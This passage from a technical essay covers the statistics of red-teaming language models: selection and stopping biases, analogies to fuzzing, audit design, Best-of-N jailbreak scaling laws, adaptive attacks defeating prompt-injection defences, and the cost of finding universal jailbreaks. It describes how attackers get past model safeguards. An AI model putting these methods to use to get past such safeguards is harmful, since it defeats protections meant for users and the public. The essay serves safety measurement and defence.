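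Kaur also used embeddings to compare the prompts in AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 real queries from a public log of chatbot conversations. The test prompts had an average similarity of 0.19 to one another and 0.055 to the real queries. The log mostly records ordinary use, so the test sets might still resemble what attackers send. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks to check this against.

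### Improvised prompts have no known probability

Red-teamers who make up prompts can't record *Q*(*x*) for each one, as a program drawing from a list can. The probability that they think of a particular prompt depends on their experience, their instructions, what a colleague recently tried and what the model has just answered.

*Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026), a study of practitioners, found that their goals also shaped the prompts they wrote, and that they prioritized new ways of breaking a model over the context in which harm might arise. Only three participants reported developing techniques for multi-turn conversations. If a team tests only single prompts, *Q* is zero for every failure that appears only in longer conversations.

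The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists other factors that affect which risks a red team covers, including who is on the team, how many rounds of attack it makes and which tools the model can use. Two teams testing the same model will therefore have different values of *Q*, and neither will know what its value is.

Badly chosen prompts can also lead testers to count harmless answers as failures. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a published set of 160 "harmful" requests, one of which asked for tips on using adult dating apps. In the category for political activities, where attacks on two OpenAI models had succeeded over 80% of the time, they judged that answering would clearly break OpenAI's policy for only one of the ten requests. Seven were borderline and two were harmless. They recommend that testers state in advance which distribution of harmful requests a success rate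 is meant to describe, so that others can check whether the test prompts fit it.

### Picking the most promising variant

Selection can also distort the local estimates that similarity smoothing relies on. In the passport example, the team averaged its role-play results for three other documents. That average could be too high if the testers drafted ten role-play wordings for each document and sent only the one that looked most dangerous.

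If failure probabilities vary between wordings with a standard deviation of one order of magnitude, the worst of ten wordings typically fails about 35 times as often as the median one. Testers who are good at spotting the worst wording will report its rate for every document. The average of those rates then estimates the failure rate for the worst of ten wordings of the passport request, and is much too high for most wordings users would type.

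Testers who choose wordings by their results also tend to overestimate the failure rate, because the highest results are partly luck. Suppose all ten wordings fail exactly 5% of the time, and the team samples 20 outputs from each. The wording with the most failures will show a rate of 13% on average. In *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?*, Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2019) prove that choosing an option for its high results biases its estimate upwards, provided that the results didn't also affect how much data the tester collected.

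Sampling new outputs for the chosen wording removes the effect of luck, and the estimate returns to 5%. But if that wording really is worse than the others, sampling new outputs doesn't change the estimate.

Chouldechova and colleagues show how much picking the best result can raise success rates. An earlier comparison of 17 jailbreak methods counted a request as a success if any of about 50 attempts worked, but gave plain requests only one attempt. On Llama 2 7B, it reported success rates of 31% for plain requests and 88% for the best method. When Chouldechova and colleagues gave each plain request 50 attempts at a temperature of 2.0, 83% of the requests succeeded. They used a different judge, so the two studies are not strictly comparable, but most of the other methods in the earlier comparison had scored below 60% on this model.

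### Stopping at the first failure

Many testers stop as soon as a prompt works. If that took *N* attempts, 1/*N* looks like a natural estimate of the failure probability *p*. But *N* equals *n* with probability $p(1-p)^{n-1}$, so the average estimate is

$$E\!\left[\frac1N\right] = \sum_{n=1}^{\infty} \frac{p(1-p)^{n-1}}{n} = \frac{p \ln(1/p)}{1-p}.$$

Shin and colleagues use this as their example of how stopping can bias a result. For a true probability of 1%, testers would report 4.7% on average. One run in a hundred succeeds at the first attempt and yields an estimate of 100%, which alone adds one percentage point to the average. The relative error is larger for rarer failures. The average estimate is about 9 times too high when *p* is one in 10,000, and 14 times too high when it is one in a million.

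Leaving out unsuccessful runs makes this worse. If testers give up after 100 attempts and record only the runs that succeeded, the average estimate for a true 1% rate rises to 7.0%.

Both errors are easy to avoid if the testers record every attempt. They can divide the total number of failures by the total number of attempts across many runs. If 50 runs end in a failure after 5,000 attempts in all, the estimate is 1%. Alternatively, they can continue each run until the second failure and report $1/(N-1)$, where *N* is now the number of attempts up to that point. This estimate is exactly right on average:

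$$\sum_{n=2}^{\infty} \frac{(n-1)\,p^2(1-p)^{n-2}}{n-1} = p^2 \sum_{n=2}^{\infty} (1-p)^{n-2} = p.$$

### Dropping what doesn't work

Giving up on unpromising prompts has the opposite effect. Suppose a technique works 10% of the time. A tester tries it ten times, drops it if every attempt fails, and otherwise makes 90 more attempts. The tester has a 35% chance of dropping it and recording a rate of zero. Otherwise, the recorded rate averages only 10.5%, because the extra attempts dilute the lucky start. The overall average is 6.9%, about a third below the true rate.

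Shin and colleagues give a general formula for the error. If $\hat\mu$ is the recorded rate for an option, μ its true rate and *N* the number of attempts, then

$$E[\hat\mu - \mu] = -\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(\hat\mu, N)}{E[N]}.$$

The recorded rate is too low on average when good results lead to more attempts (positive covariance), and too high when they lead the tester to stop (negative covariance). A red team that drops weak techniques, stops when it succeeds and then reports its best technique combines all these errors, so its reported rate can be too high or too low.

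Zhang, Lv and colleagues automated this kind of search in *CART* (2026). One language model writes the test prompts, a second, the target, answers them, and a third judges the answers. The system first covers every kind of risk, then decides what to test next using Thompson sampling, a standard method that favours options with good results but keeps trying uncertain ones. For every target where the two could be compared, it found more failures than a fixed set of prompts did. Zhang and colleagues say the results do not estimate how often failures occur in use, because the system deliberately concentrates on weaknesses.

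The formula for the bias can't fully correct such results because it assumes that each option has a fixed success rate. The model that writes CART's prompts is shown earlier prompts, answers and scores, so its prompts about a given risk may get better as the run goes on.

### A whole campaign as one trial

Kaur solves this by counting an adaptive campaign as a single trial, however many prompts it contains. An expert who sends a hundred prompts, each based on the last answer, has run one trial. To run another, the team has to start again with a different tester or random seed and carry nothing over from the first.

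An unsuccessful campaign can still be strong evidence of safety. Suppose a campaign breaks 90% of models with a certain weakness, but only 10% of acceptable models. An unsuccessful campaign is then nine times as likely if the model is acceptable (90% versus 10%). To get equally strong evidence that a model's failure rate is one in 2,000 rather than one in 1,000, a team would need about 4,400 independent prompts without a failure.

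A campaign with a high success rate can still provide little evidence about a model. If it breaks 90% of weak models and 85% of acceptable ones, it is only 1.5 times as likely to fail against an acceptable model as against a weak one. To measure the 90%, a team has to run the campaign on models known to have the weakness. Kaur writes that laboratories often build such models but almost never report how often their testers break them. These calculations concern whether a determined tester can make the model fail, not how often users would see failures.

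### Adaptive search in software testing

Software engineers have measured how far adaptive search can distort an estimate. They test programs with fuzzers, tools that run a program on huge numbers of randomly altered inputs to see whether it crashes. A blackbox fuzzer always alters the same starting inputs, called seeds, so its inputs are independent draws from a fixed distribution. A greybox fuzzer records which parts of the code each input reaches. When an input reaches new code, the fuzzer adds it to the seeds.

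Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, treats software testing as a problem of ecology. An ecologist who has caught insects in a rainforest wants to know how likely the next one is to belong to a new species. In a program, each behaviour, such as a path through the code, is a species. If a campaign has found no bugs, the tester wants to know the residual risk, the chance that the next input will reveal one. A bug would be a new species, so the residual risk can't exceed the chance that the next input reveals a new species. Good–Turing estimation estimates that chance as the share of inputs whose species occurred only once.

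Böhme ran AFL, a greybox fuzzer, on six security-critical programs for a total of 8.2 months. The estimates were reasonably accurate and improved with more inputs, even though a greybox fuzzer's inputs are not independent.

Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021) later found, in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, that estimators designed for blackbox fuzzing substantially underestimate the risk in greybox campaigns. They call the cause adaptive bias, because the fuzzer's chance of hitting a particular bug goes up as it adds better seeds. An engineer who stopped when the estimate fell to an acceptable level might have needed a campaign orders of magnitude longer for the actual risk to fall that far.

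The estimate comes out too low because it averages in old inputs from a distribution the fuzzer no longer draws from. Suppose a fuzzer has run 990,000 inputs and has seen every species it found at least twice. It then reaches an unexplored part of the program, and 100 of the next 10,000 inputs each reveal a new species that doesn't occur again. The Good–Turing estimate is 100 out of a million, or 0.01%, but the discovery rate among the latest 10,000 inputs was 1%, a hundred times higher.

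*Security Guarantees for Automated Software Testing* (Liyanage, 2021) reports that adaptive bias shrinks as a campaign goes on. Liyanage also found that discovery probability plotted against the number of inputs, both on logarithmic scales, falls in a roughly straight line. For most programs, a line fitted to the first 10,000 inputs explained more than 97% of the variation over campaigns of a billion inputs.

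Liyanage, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Extrapolating Coverage Rate in Greybox Fuzzing*, turned this into a prediction method. They take a stretch of a greybox campaign during which the seeds change relatively little, and shuffle its results. The shuffled results behave like those of a blackbox campaign with the same average distribution, so the usual estimators apply to them. They repeat this for many stretches, then fit a straight line to the estimates on logarithmic scales to predict how quickly the fuzzer will reach new code.

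The tests covered five programs, with 30 week-long campaigns each. An existing method from ecology, which ignores adaptive bias, gave predictions that were too low for four of the five programs. For predictions half as far ahead as the campaign had already run, the new method's error was at least an order of magnitude smaller on four programs. Its typical error barely changed as predictions reached further ahead, especially once a campaign had run for more than 50 hours.

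### When the estimate is too high

Good–Turing estimation can also overestimate, even without adaptive bias. A single input can reach hundreds of new pieces of code, and the usual method counts each piece separately. If the first input reaches 23 pieces, the method estimates a probability of 23, even though a probability cannot exceed 1.

Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, count inputs instead of pieces of code. Their estimate is the share of inputs that reached at least one piece of code that no other input reached. In a 24-hour blackbox campaign on the font library FreeType, 59 inputs reached a total of 425 such pieces. When the fuzzer ran as many further inputs as it had in the whole campaign, 58 of them reached new code. The estimate from counting inputs was almost exactly right, while counting pieces of code gave one seven times too high.

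Across eight programs, the median error of the new estimate was about a fifth of the old one's. The difference matters most for deciding when to stop testing. In blackbox tests of the database program SQLite, the chance of reaching new code fell below one in 1,000 after 6.4 minutes on average. The new estimate fell below that level after 7.2 minutes, and the old one after almost six hours.

Both estimates were much higher than the chance of finding a bug, because most new code contains none. In four programs with known bugs, the old estimate was about 125 to 3,600 times too high, and the new one about 40 to 350 times too high.

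Lee and Böhme also tested three estimators designed for greybox fuzzing. Reset counts only what has happened since the fuzzer last added a seed. Mean Local makes a separate estimate for each seed and averages them according to how often the fuzzer uses each one. The third is Mean Local with inputs counted in place of pieces of code. These are the average errors over 24-hour campaigns on eight programs:

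| Estimator | Direction of error | Orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|
| Reset | Too low | 3.4 |
| Mean Local | Too high | 1.9 |
| Mean Local, counting inputs | Too high | 1.5 |

Mean Local's error of 1.5 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 30, arises partly because it gives a high default estimate to seeds the fuzzer has added but not yet used. Reset's error is more dangerous because an estimate 2,500 times too low could leave a serious bug in place.

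Researchers still disagree about when the estimates for greybox fuzzing become reliable. One proposal is to wait until as many pieces of code have been reached exactly once as exactly twice. In *Evaluating Impact of Coverage Feedback on Estimators for Maximum Reachability in Fuzzing*, Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues (2026) set out a plan to test this proposal. They will run the same fuzzer with and without coverage feedback, from the same starting seeds, and check whether the two estimates of how much code is reachable agree at that point. They will also use artificial programs for which the amount of reachable code is known.

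### How far the comparison with fuzzing goes

Red-teaming a language model resembles greybox fuzzing. Testers who learn from the model's answers also get better at finding failures, so their average success rate over the whole campaign can be lower than their current rate. One discovery also often leads to many others. A team that finds a new role-play trick may write 40 prompts that use it. If the team counts them as 40 separate discoveries, it will overestimate how much remains to be found, as happens in fuzzing when every new piece of code is counted. Counting each trick once would be closer to what Lee and Böhme do.

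A red team could also copy the experiment that Attanayake and colleagues have planned by having a language model write attack prompts twice, once with access to the target's answers and once without. The difference in success rates would measure how much the search gains from adapting.

The main difference is that a fuzzer has a natural list of things to discover, while a language model has none. A program has a fixed number of pieces of code, and a previously unseen bug counts as a new species, so the chance of discovering something new is an upper bound on the chance of a new bug. A language model can give a harmful answer to a familiar prompt on the hundredth attempt, when the team thinks there is nothing new to discover. The team can count each kind of harmful output as a species, but then the estimate depends on how finely the team divides the outputs into kinds.

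Fuzzers can also run a billion inputs, far more than the thousands of outputs a red team typically has. A crash is usually a clear sign that something went wrong, whereas a red team typically relies on a judge that makes mistakes.

In both fields, residual risk is the chance that the next test finds a failure, which may differ from the chance that the next use causes one. Böhme imagines a client who wants the fuzzer's chance of finding a vulnerability to be below one in 100 million. Even if the tester could establish this exactly, people might use the program with inputs that the fuzzer rarely generates. Likewise, a perfect estimate for a red team would give the chance that the team's own next prompt elicits a harmful output.

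### A random audit alongside the search

A team that needs both a failure rate and a list of failures can split its budget between an audit and an adaptive search. The audit tests a random sample of prompts from actual use, or from the best available substitute. In the search, testers can follow any lead they like.

The team fixes the audit's size in advance, draws each prompt with a known probability, takes one output from each and records every result. It doesn't stop early when a prompt fails or replace prompts that look dull. The search doesn't need these rules, because the team uses it to find failures and never reports its success rate as the failure rate in use.

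The team can use the search to decide where to audit more heavily. In the example at the start of this section, a random audit of 30,000 prompts would contain about 30 of the risky kind, and there is a 55% chance that none of them would fail. Suppose instead that the team finds the risky kind through the search and writes a rule for recognising it. The team applies the rule to a log of a million prompts, without running the model, and finds 1,000 matches (0.1%). It then runs the model on all 1,000 and sees 20 failures.

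The rate for the risky kind is therefore about 2%, with a 95% interval from 1.2% to 3.1%, so it adds between $1.2 \times 10^{-5}$ and $3.1 \times 10^{-5}$ to the overall failure rate. If 30,000 random prompts of the ordinary kind all pass, the rule of three limits that kind's contribution to about $10^{-4}$. The overall rate is then between roughly one in 80,000 and one in 8,000. The team needed the search to find the risky kind and the log to estimate how much it matters in use.

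The 1,000 prompts have to come from the log. Prompts that testers wrote during the search are likely to elicit harmful outputs more often than users' prompts do, because the testers were looking for prompts that elicit them. Similarly, the worst of ten wordings elicits harmful outputs more often than the median wording.

The audit can also check smoothed estimates. Before running each audit prompt, the team uses the search results for similar prompts to predict its failure probability. It then compares the sum of these predictions with the number of failures observed. If the predictions for 3,000 random prompts add up to 15 failures but only three occur, the predictions are too high on average. With three observed failures, the 95% interval for the expected number is 0.6 to 8.8, so the predictions are between 1.7 and 24 times too high. The correction that Fisch and colleagues use for incomplete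 tables gives a valid estimate of the average failure probability, because the team chose the audited prompts at random.

A total can hide errors that cancel out, so the team should also compare predictions and results within groups, such as the prompts with the highest and lowest predictions. It can audit the high group more heavily, as long as it records each prompt's probability of being selected. It should also audit the low group, because any serious weakness that the search missed will be there. The same judge should assess the search and the audit, since a change of judge could look like an error in the predictions. Zhang and colleagues found that different judges mostly agreed on whether an answer was a failure but agreed less on how serious it was, so comparing counts of failures is safer.

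An audit of a few thousand prompts can expose badly wrong estimates, such as when a group predicted to be safe fails 1% of the time. But it's too small to confirm that a very low estimate is right.

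## What happens when attackers respond to the model

A random audit estimates the failure rate for the prompts that users send now. Attackers draw their prompts from a different distribution and keep changing them. *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (2026) explains that an attacker who reads the model's response can learn where a defence is weak and revise the next attempt, whereas prompts in a fixed test set stay the same however the model responds. This breaks the stability premise, because the model's answers now influence which prompts it receives.

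### The average and the reachable maximum

Suppose prompts vary in twenty features, each either present or absent, giving $2^{20}$, or 1,048,576, combinations. One combination always produces a harmful output and the others never do. If all combinations are equally common, the average failure rate is about one in a million, but the highest failure probability for any combination is 1.

For the same failure rate, how soon an attacker finds the bad combination depends on what the model's answers reveal. If the model gives the same refusal to every other combination, the attacker has to try them one by one, which takes about 524,000 attempts on average. If each answer shows whether the last change brought the prompt closer to working, the attacker can settle one feature at a time and needs at most 21 attempts.

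For an attacker who can afford *B* attempts, the quantity that matters is

$$M_B = \max_{1 \le i \le B} f(x_i),$$

where the attacker chooses each prompt $x_i$ after seeing the answers to the earlier ones. This is the worst-query risk again, except that nobody can write down the list of prompts in advance.

The failure rate puts only a weak limit on this maximum. Since *R*(*P*) is a sum that includes the term *P*(*x*)*f*(*x*), every prompt satisfies

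$$f(x) \le \frac{R(P)}{P(x)}.$$

If the overall failure rate is one in a million, a prompt that accounts for one in 1,000 uses can fail at most 0.1% of the time. But a prompt that accounts for less than one in a million uses could fail every time without exceeding that overall rate. Many attack prompts are texts that ordinary users would almost never write.

### What a finite test leaves open

For any finite set of tested prompts, we can construct a second pattern of failure probabilities that matches the true one on every tested prompt and equals 1 everywhere else. The test results are equally probable under both patterns, so we can't tell from the results which one is true. With twenty features, 1,000 tested combinations are less than 0.1% of the total, and the two patterns can differ on all the rest.

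To exclude the second pattern, a team has to assume something like the logarithmic condition for similar prompts. Suppose that changing one feature multiplies the failure probability by at most ten. Then

$$f(x) \le \min_i \; 10^{\,d(x,x_i)} f(x_i),$$

where the $x_i$ are now the tested combinations and *d* is the number of features in which two combinations differ.

Each tested combination has 20 others one change away and 190 two changes away, so 1,000 tested combinations and their neighbors within two changes make up at most 211,000 combinations. About 80% of all combinations are therefore at least three changes from every tested one, however the team picks its tests. If the team knew only that each tested combination failed at most once in 10,000 outputs, its upper limit on the failure rate of these distant combinations would be 10% or higher. With only 100 clean outputs per tested combination,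 the limit is 3% for the combination itself and exceeds 100% two changes away.

A factor of ten per change may also be far too optimistic. In the experiments by Angell and colleagues, one ordinary rewording changed the estimated failure probability by a factor of 300 million.

Real attackers can choose from many more than a million combinations. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, collected 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, which combine into more than 100 million valid attacks. They tested a random sample of 1,000, at most 0.001% of the total, looking for universal jailbreaks, meaning attacks that work on at least 75% of the harmful requests in a domain such as biology or hacking. They found none for two of the four leading models. By the rule of three, this limits the share of universal jailbreaks for those two models to about 0.3% under their sampling scheme.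 An attacker needs only one, and that limit still allows about 300,000 among 100 million attacks.

### Trying again and again

The simplest attacker ignores the answers and keeps trying. If each independent attempt at a request succeeds with probability *f*, all *N* attempts fail with probability $(1-f)^N$, so the chance of at least one success is

$$1-(1-f)^N.$$

| Success probability per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
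|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.6% | 63% | 99.996% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |

*Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024) describes an attack that makes small random changes to a request and samples again until the model complies. The paper found no significant relationship between the changes that worked and the content of the request. Models shown successful and unsuccessful versions failed to identify what distinguished them. A method that relies on similar prompts would have had little information for predicting which versions would succeed.

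For most models, the negative logarithm of the attack's average success rate fell as a power of *N*. When the attack has succeeded on most requests, that logarithm nearly equals the share of requests on which it has failed, so that share also fell roughly as a power of *N*. This was puzzling because the chance that the attack keeps failing on any single request falls exponentially, which is much faster.

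The explanation, from Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, is that requests differ in *f*. If *p*(*f*) is the density of *f* across requests, the share still unbroken after *N* attempts is

$$S(N) = \int_0^1 (1-f)^N\,p(f)\,df.$$

If *f* is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the integral is $1/(N+1)$, so one request in ten is unbroken after 9 attempts and one in a hundred after 99. The easy requests break almost at once, and those that remain mostly have *f* below about 1/*N*. How fast the curve falls therefore depends on how many requests have a very small *f*.

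More generally, suppose that the density near zero is about $C f^{\,b-1}$ for some constants *C* and *b*. For small *f*, $(1-f)^N$ is close to $e^{-Nf}$. Substituting $u = Nf$ gives

$$S(N) \approx C\int_0^\infty f^{\,b-1}e^{-Nf}\,df = C\,N^{-b}\int_0^\infty u^{\,b-1}e^{-u}\,du.$$

The last integral doesn't depend on *N*, so *S*(*N*) is proportional to $N^{-b}$. A smaller *b* means that more requests are very hard to break and that the curve falls more slowly. Schaeffer and colleagues also prove that, under mild conditions, a power law in *N* implies a density of this form near zero. The theory accounts for an exception, Llama 3 8B, whose success rate rose faster than any power law. Every request to that model broke within the sampling budget, so no group of very hard requests slowed the curve.

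### Predicting success after thousands of attempts

A power law would let a tester predict the result of a long attack from a short one. Feng and colleagues, who fit a beta distribution to the spread of *f*, use its first parameter α as the exponent. If the success rate after *n* attempts is $A_n$, their prediction for *N* attempts is

$$\hat A_N = 1-(1-A_n)\left(\frac{n}{N}\right)^{\alpha}.$$

If 80% of requests break within 100 attempts and α is 0.4, the prediction for 1,000 attempts is $1 - 0.2 \times 0.1^{0.4}$, or 92%.

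They compared this with a naive method that uses each request's observed success rate as its *f*. The naive method predicts that a request with no successes in 100 attempts will never break, because its *f* is zero. Over twelve combinations of attack, model and judge, the beta model used 100 attempts to predict the results of 1,000 and was off by an average of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for the naive method. In one case, random changes to the text broke 92.6% of requests to GPT-4.1-mini within 1,000 attempts. The beta model had predicted 89.4% and the naive method 77.2%.

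A test with one attempt per request can also rank attacks wrongly. Against the same model, random changes to the text did worse than a trained attack after one attempt but better after 15 attempts.

The beta distribution doesn't always fit. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) tested an attack that broke some requests on nearly every attempt and others rarely, and left many unbroken after 100 attempts. A single beta curve couldn't represent this, so the paper added a group of requests with *f* exactly zero. It attributes the poor fit to the assumed mixture. The data don't determine how large such a group is. If 40% of requests are unbroken after 100 attempts and their *f* is zero, the success rate will never exceed 60%. If their *f* is one in 1,000, another 1,000 attempts will break about 63% of those requests and raise the success rate to about 85%.

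*Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) disputes the power law. Its model assumes that the logarithm of *f* follows a bell curve across requests, so extremely hard requests are rarer than under a beta distribution and the exponent keeps growing with *N*. With the values fitted to Qwen2.5-7B, the formula predicts that about 37% of requests remain unbroken after 100 attempts, 7% after 1,000 and 0.4% after 10,000. The first tenfold increase in attempts divides the unbroken share by about 5 and the second by about 17, whereas a power law would divide it by the same number each time.

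Biroli tested the two statistical models on 400 requests, using 100 attempts per request to predict results at 10,000. In predicting the share of requests still unbroken, one was typically off by a factor of about 1.2 on both Qwen models tested, while the beta model was off by factors of 1.7 and 1.9. A power law that overestimates this share makes the target model look safer than it is.

Some researchers had reported that the power law changes to an exponential fall after many attempts. Biroli attributes this to small test sets. Once nearly all 400 requests have broken, the curve depends on the hardest one, and the chance that any single request stays unbroken falls exponentially with more attempts. With more requests, the change would come later.

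All these curves describe what a judge counts as success. In a blind human audit of outputs from the smaller Qwen model, only 14% of those flagged by Biroli's main judge were harmful, compared with 79% for a stricter judge. The predictions held up under both judges, but the success rates differed greatly. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) repeated unchanged requests and got an apparent success rate of 100% with a judge that only looked for refusal phrases. The rate was 50% with a stricter judge and 42% in an informal manual review.

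The mathematics also assumes that every attempt comes from the same distribution. Biroli says the model doesn't describe attacks that revise a prompt step by step. In those attacks, *f* changes from one attempt to the next, and a curve fitted to the first 100 attempts may predict the next 100 poorly.

### Fixed and adaptive attacks on the same defences

The most direct evidence comes from *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), which tried both kinds of attack on 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. Most of the papers that introduced these defences had reported attack success rates near zero, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

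Two defences that change the model's instructions let through as few as 1% of the fixed attacks in a standard benchmark, but more than 95% of adaptive ones. For a model trained to resist injections, the attack success rate rose from 2% to 96%. A detector called PIGuard did better than most defences, but still missed 71% of adaptive attacks. Attackers beat a defence called MELON 76% of the time without knowing how it worked, and 95% of the time when they knew. Nasr and colleagues checked the successes by hand, so mistakes by an automated judge don't explain the results.

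They also ran a competition with over 500 human participants. On a selected set of scenarios, an automated search succeeded in 69%, while the humans succeeded in all of them. A scenario counted as a human success if any participant broke it, so the human figure measures what a large group can do rather than what a typical attacker can do.

These comparisons don't isolate the effect of adapting. The adaptive attackers also had far more computing power than the original tests used, and Nasr and colleagues deliberately set no tight limit on it. Some of the increase from 2% to 96% may come from that extra computing power.

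Other comparisons found smaller gaps. In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026), the most successful fixed attack on each defence worked 21.7% of the time on average with Qwen3-4B, while the most successful adaptive attack worked 41.8% of the time. With Llama-3.1-8B, the gap was 11.5 percentage points. The adaptive attacks were too resource-intensive to run on every case, so the paper used 40 cases per model. These were selected because they were vulnerable, so the rates don't apply to the whole benchmark.

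*False Floors* (2026) tested a very limited form of adaptation, in which the attacker chose a template for each model using separate training data. Success rose from 70.3% with one fixed template to 80.6%. The gain depends heavily on how the results are weighted, and one version of the calculation gives only 1.3 points. The attacker did worse against GPT-4o. The share of outputs showing the model had recognised the attack fell from 6.2% to 2.3%, but one model accounted for most of the drop.

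Defences may do so well on fixed attacks because their developers used known attacks to build them. Training a model to refuse a published prompt lowers *f* for that prompt, but perhaps not for variants an attacker could make. Similarity smoothing would then do particularly badly, because the tested neighbours are prompts the developer has fixed, and an untested variant could have a much higher failure probability than any of them.

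### How much effort an attack takes

When a determined attacker will probably succeed eventually, testers can report how much work it takes. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, measures this work in expert time. It found vulnerabilities in every system it tested. For certain kinds of request, its *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart. According to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the time needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours between model generations.

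The effort needed to jailbreak a model depends on the subject as well as the model. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by the head of the institute's red team, describes a model that took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse and about ten minutes for other kinds of harm. Developers have concentrated their defences on a few subjects. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that the team needed about six hours to get hacking advice from what was then OpenAI's newest ChatGPT.

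Times to a first success vary a lot by chance. If successes arrived at a constant rate and each figure came from a single search, the times for two equally resistant models would differ by a factor of 40 or more in about 5% of comparisons. Experts learn as they search, so their times probably vary less than that. Still, one long search is weak evidence that a model is hard to break. Several independent searches of each model would show how much of a difference between models is due to chance.

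Timm and colleagues, from the research organisation FAR.AI, report effort in dollars. These are their results for the four models they compared in July 2026:

| Model | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random attacks | In 500 attacks designed by an expert | Cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | about $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | about $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | none found |
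| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | none found |

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) puts the cost of finding a universal jailbreak above an estimated $14,000 for the two models where none was found. The dollar figures apply to an attacker who already has FAR.AI's tools, so they are more useful for comparing models than for estimating what an attacker would actually pay. The automated evaluators missed 23.6% of the successful jailbreaks in a human-labelled sample, so the jailbreak counts may be too low.

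The expert's attacks used the same building blocks as the random ones, but for Gemini 3.1 Pro the share of universal jailbreaks was 46% with the expert's attacks and 1.8% with the random ones. A failure rate averaged over random combinations was therefore a very poor estimate of what a knowledgeable attacker could achieve. The random results were a much better guide to where the weaknesses lay. Across the five domains for Grok and Gemini, the order of success rates was nearly the same for random and expert attacks (rank correlation 0.93).

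Neither set of attacks was adaptive. Timm and colleagues excluded methods that search against the live model because running them on so many combinations would have cost too much. They note that these methods can be especially effective against the most resistant models, where fixed attacks stop making progress. The $14,000 figure is a lower limit on the cost of random search with this toolkit, but an adaptive attack could be cheaper.

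Measures of effort also count only the work of finding a prompt. If one person spends six hours finding a prompt that works and then publishes it, the next person doesn't need to search. Suppose the model always fails on a certain prompt, and that prompt goes from almost no use to one in 10,000 queries. This adds $10^{-4}$ to the failure rate. If the rate was one in a million before, the increase is a hundred times that, even though the model hasn't changed.

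### Where estimates from a fixed distribution still apply

Most people who use a language model aren't trying to break it. For accidental failures, the average failure rate over ordinary use is the right quantity to estimate, and an attacker's best prompt barely affects it. But rare hostile use can still cause most of the failures, just as the risky 0.1% of prompts caused two thirds of them in the auditing example. The average also counts all failures equally, though the ones attackers want may be much more harmful than accidental ones.

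A program that generates attacks without looking at the model's answers draws its prompts from a fixed distribution, so its success rate can be estimated from a random sample of them. Repeated-attempt curves or extreme-value forecasts can extend the estimate to more attempts. Jones and colleagues limit their misuse tests to "non-adaptive adversaries" for this reason. They also used their forecasts to decide which of two models should write attack prompts on a fixed budget, when one could write more prompts than the other. Choices based on the forecasts were correct 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always making the more common choice. When the two options differed by more than a factor of 100, they were correct 79% of the time.

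Even an adaptive program has a measurable success rate if each complete run counts as one trial, as Kaur proposes for red-team campaigns. If 300 independent runs all fail, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 1% on the program's success rate per run. This bound applies to that program with that budget, but it doesn't cover a new program or an attacker who has read about the old one's failures.

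Real attackers have limited money and time, so a dangerous prompt that nobody could find for less than a million dollars matters less than one that can be found for $58. Nasr and colleagues apply a stricter standard, arguing that a defence isn't secure if a day of computing on a cluster of ordinary processors can break it. They measured whether defences could be broken rather than what it cost to break them. A day of computing could stop a casual attacker but would hardly hinder a government.

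Searching hard for failures has drawbacks for assessing everyday risk. Jones and colleagues point out that an optimiser can find failures too rare to ever arise in use. It can also miss common ones if it searches the wrong kind of prompt or gets stuck.

Developers can also update their estimates once a model is in use. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that attackers may adapt and that people may use a model in new settings. They propose tracking the highest failure probability among recent prompts and repeatedly forecasting how much longer the model can be used at low risk. Each forecast would draw on recent prompts, so a change in use would distort it less than it distorts a forecast made before release.

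This kind of monitoring requires estimating a failure probability for each prompt, and the one answer the user saw isn't enough for that. Sampling 100 outputs for each of a million prompts a day would take 100 million extra outputs. Jones and colleagues suggest sampling less by stopping early on prompts that are unlikely to be among the riskiest. Monitoring also works best when risk builds up gradually. A developer who updates the forecast once a day could fail to notice a six-hour attack until it had succeeded, and an attacker who developed the prompt on another model might need only one query.
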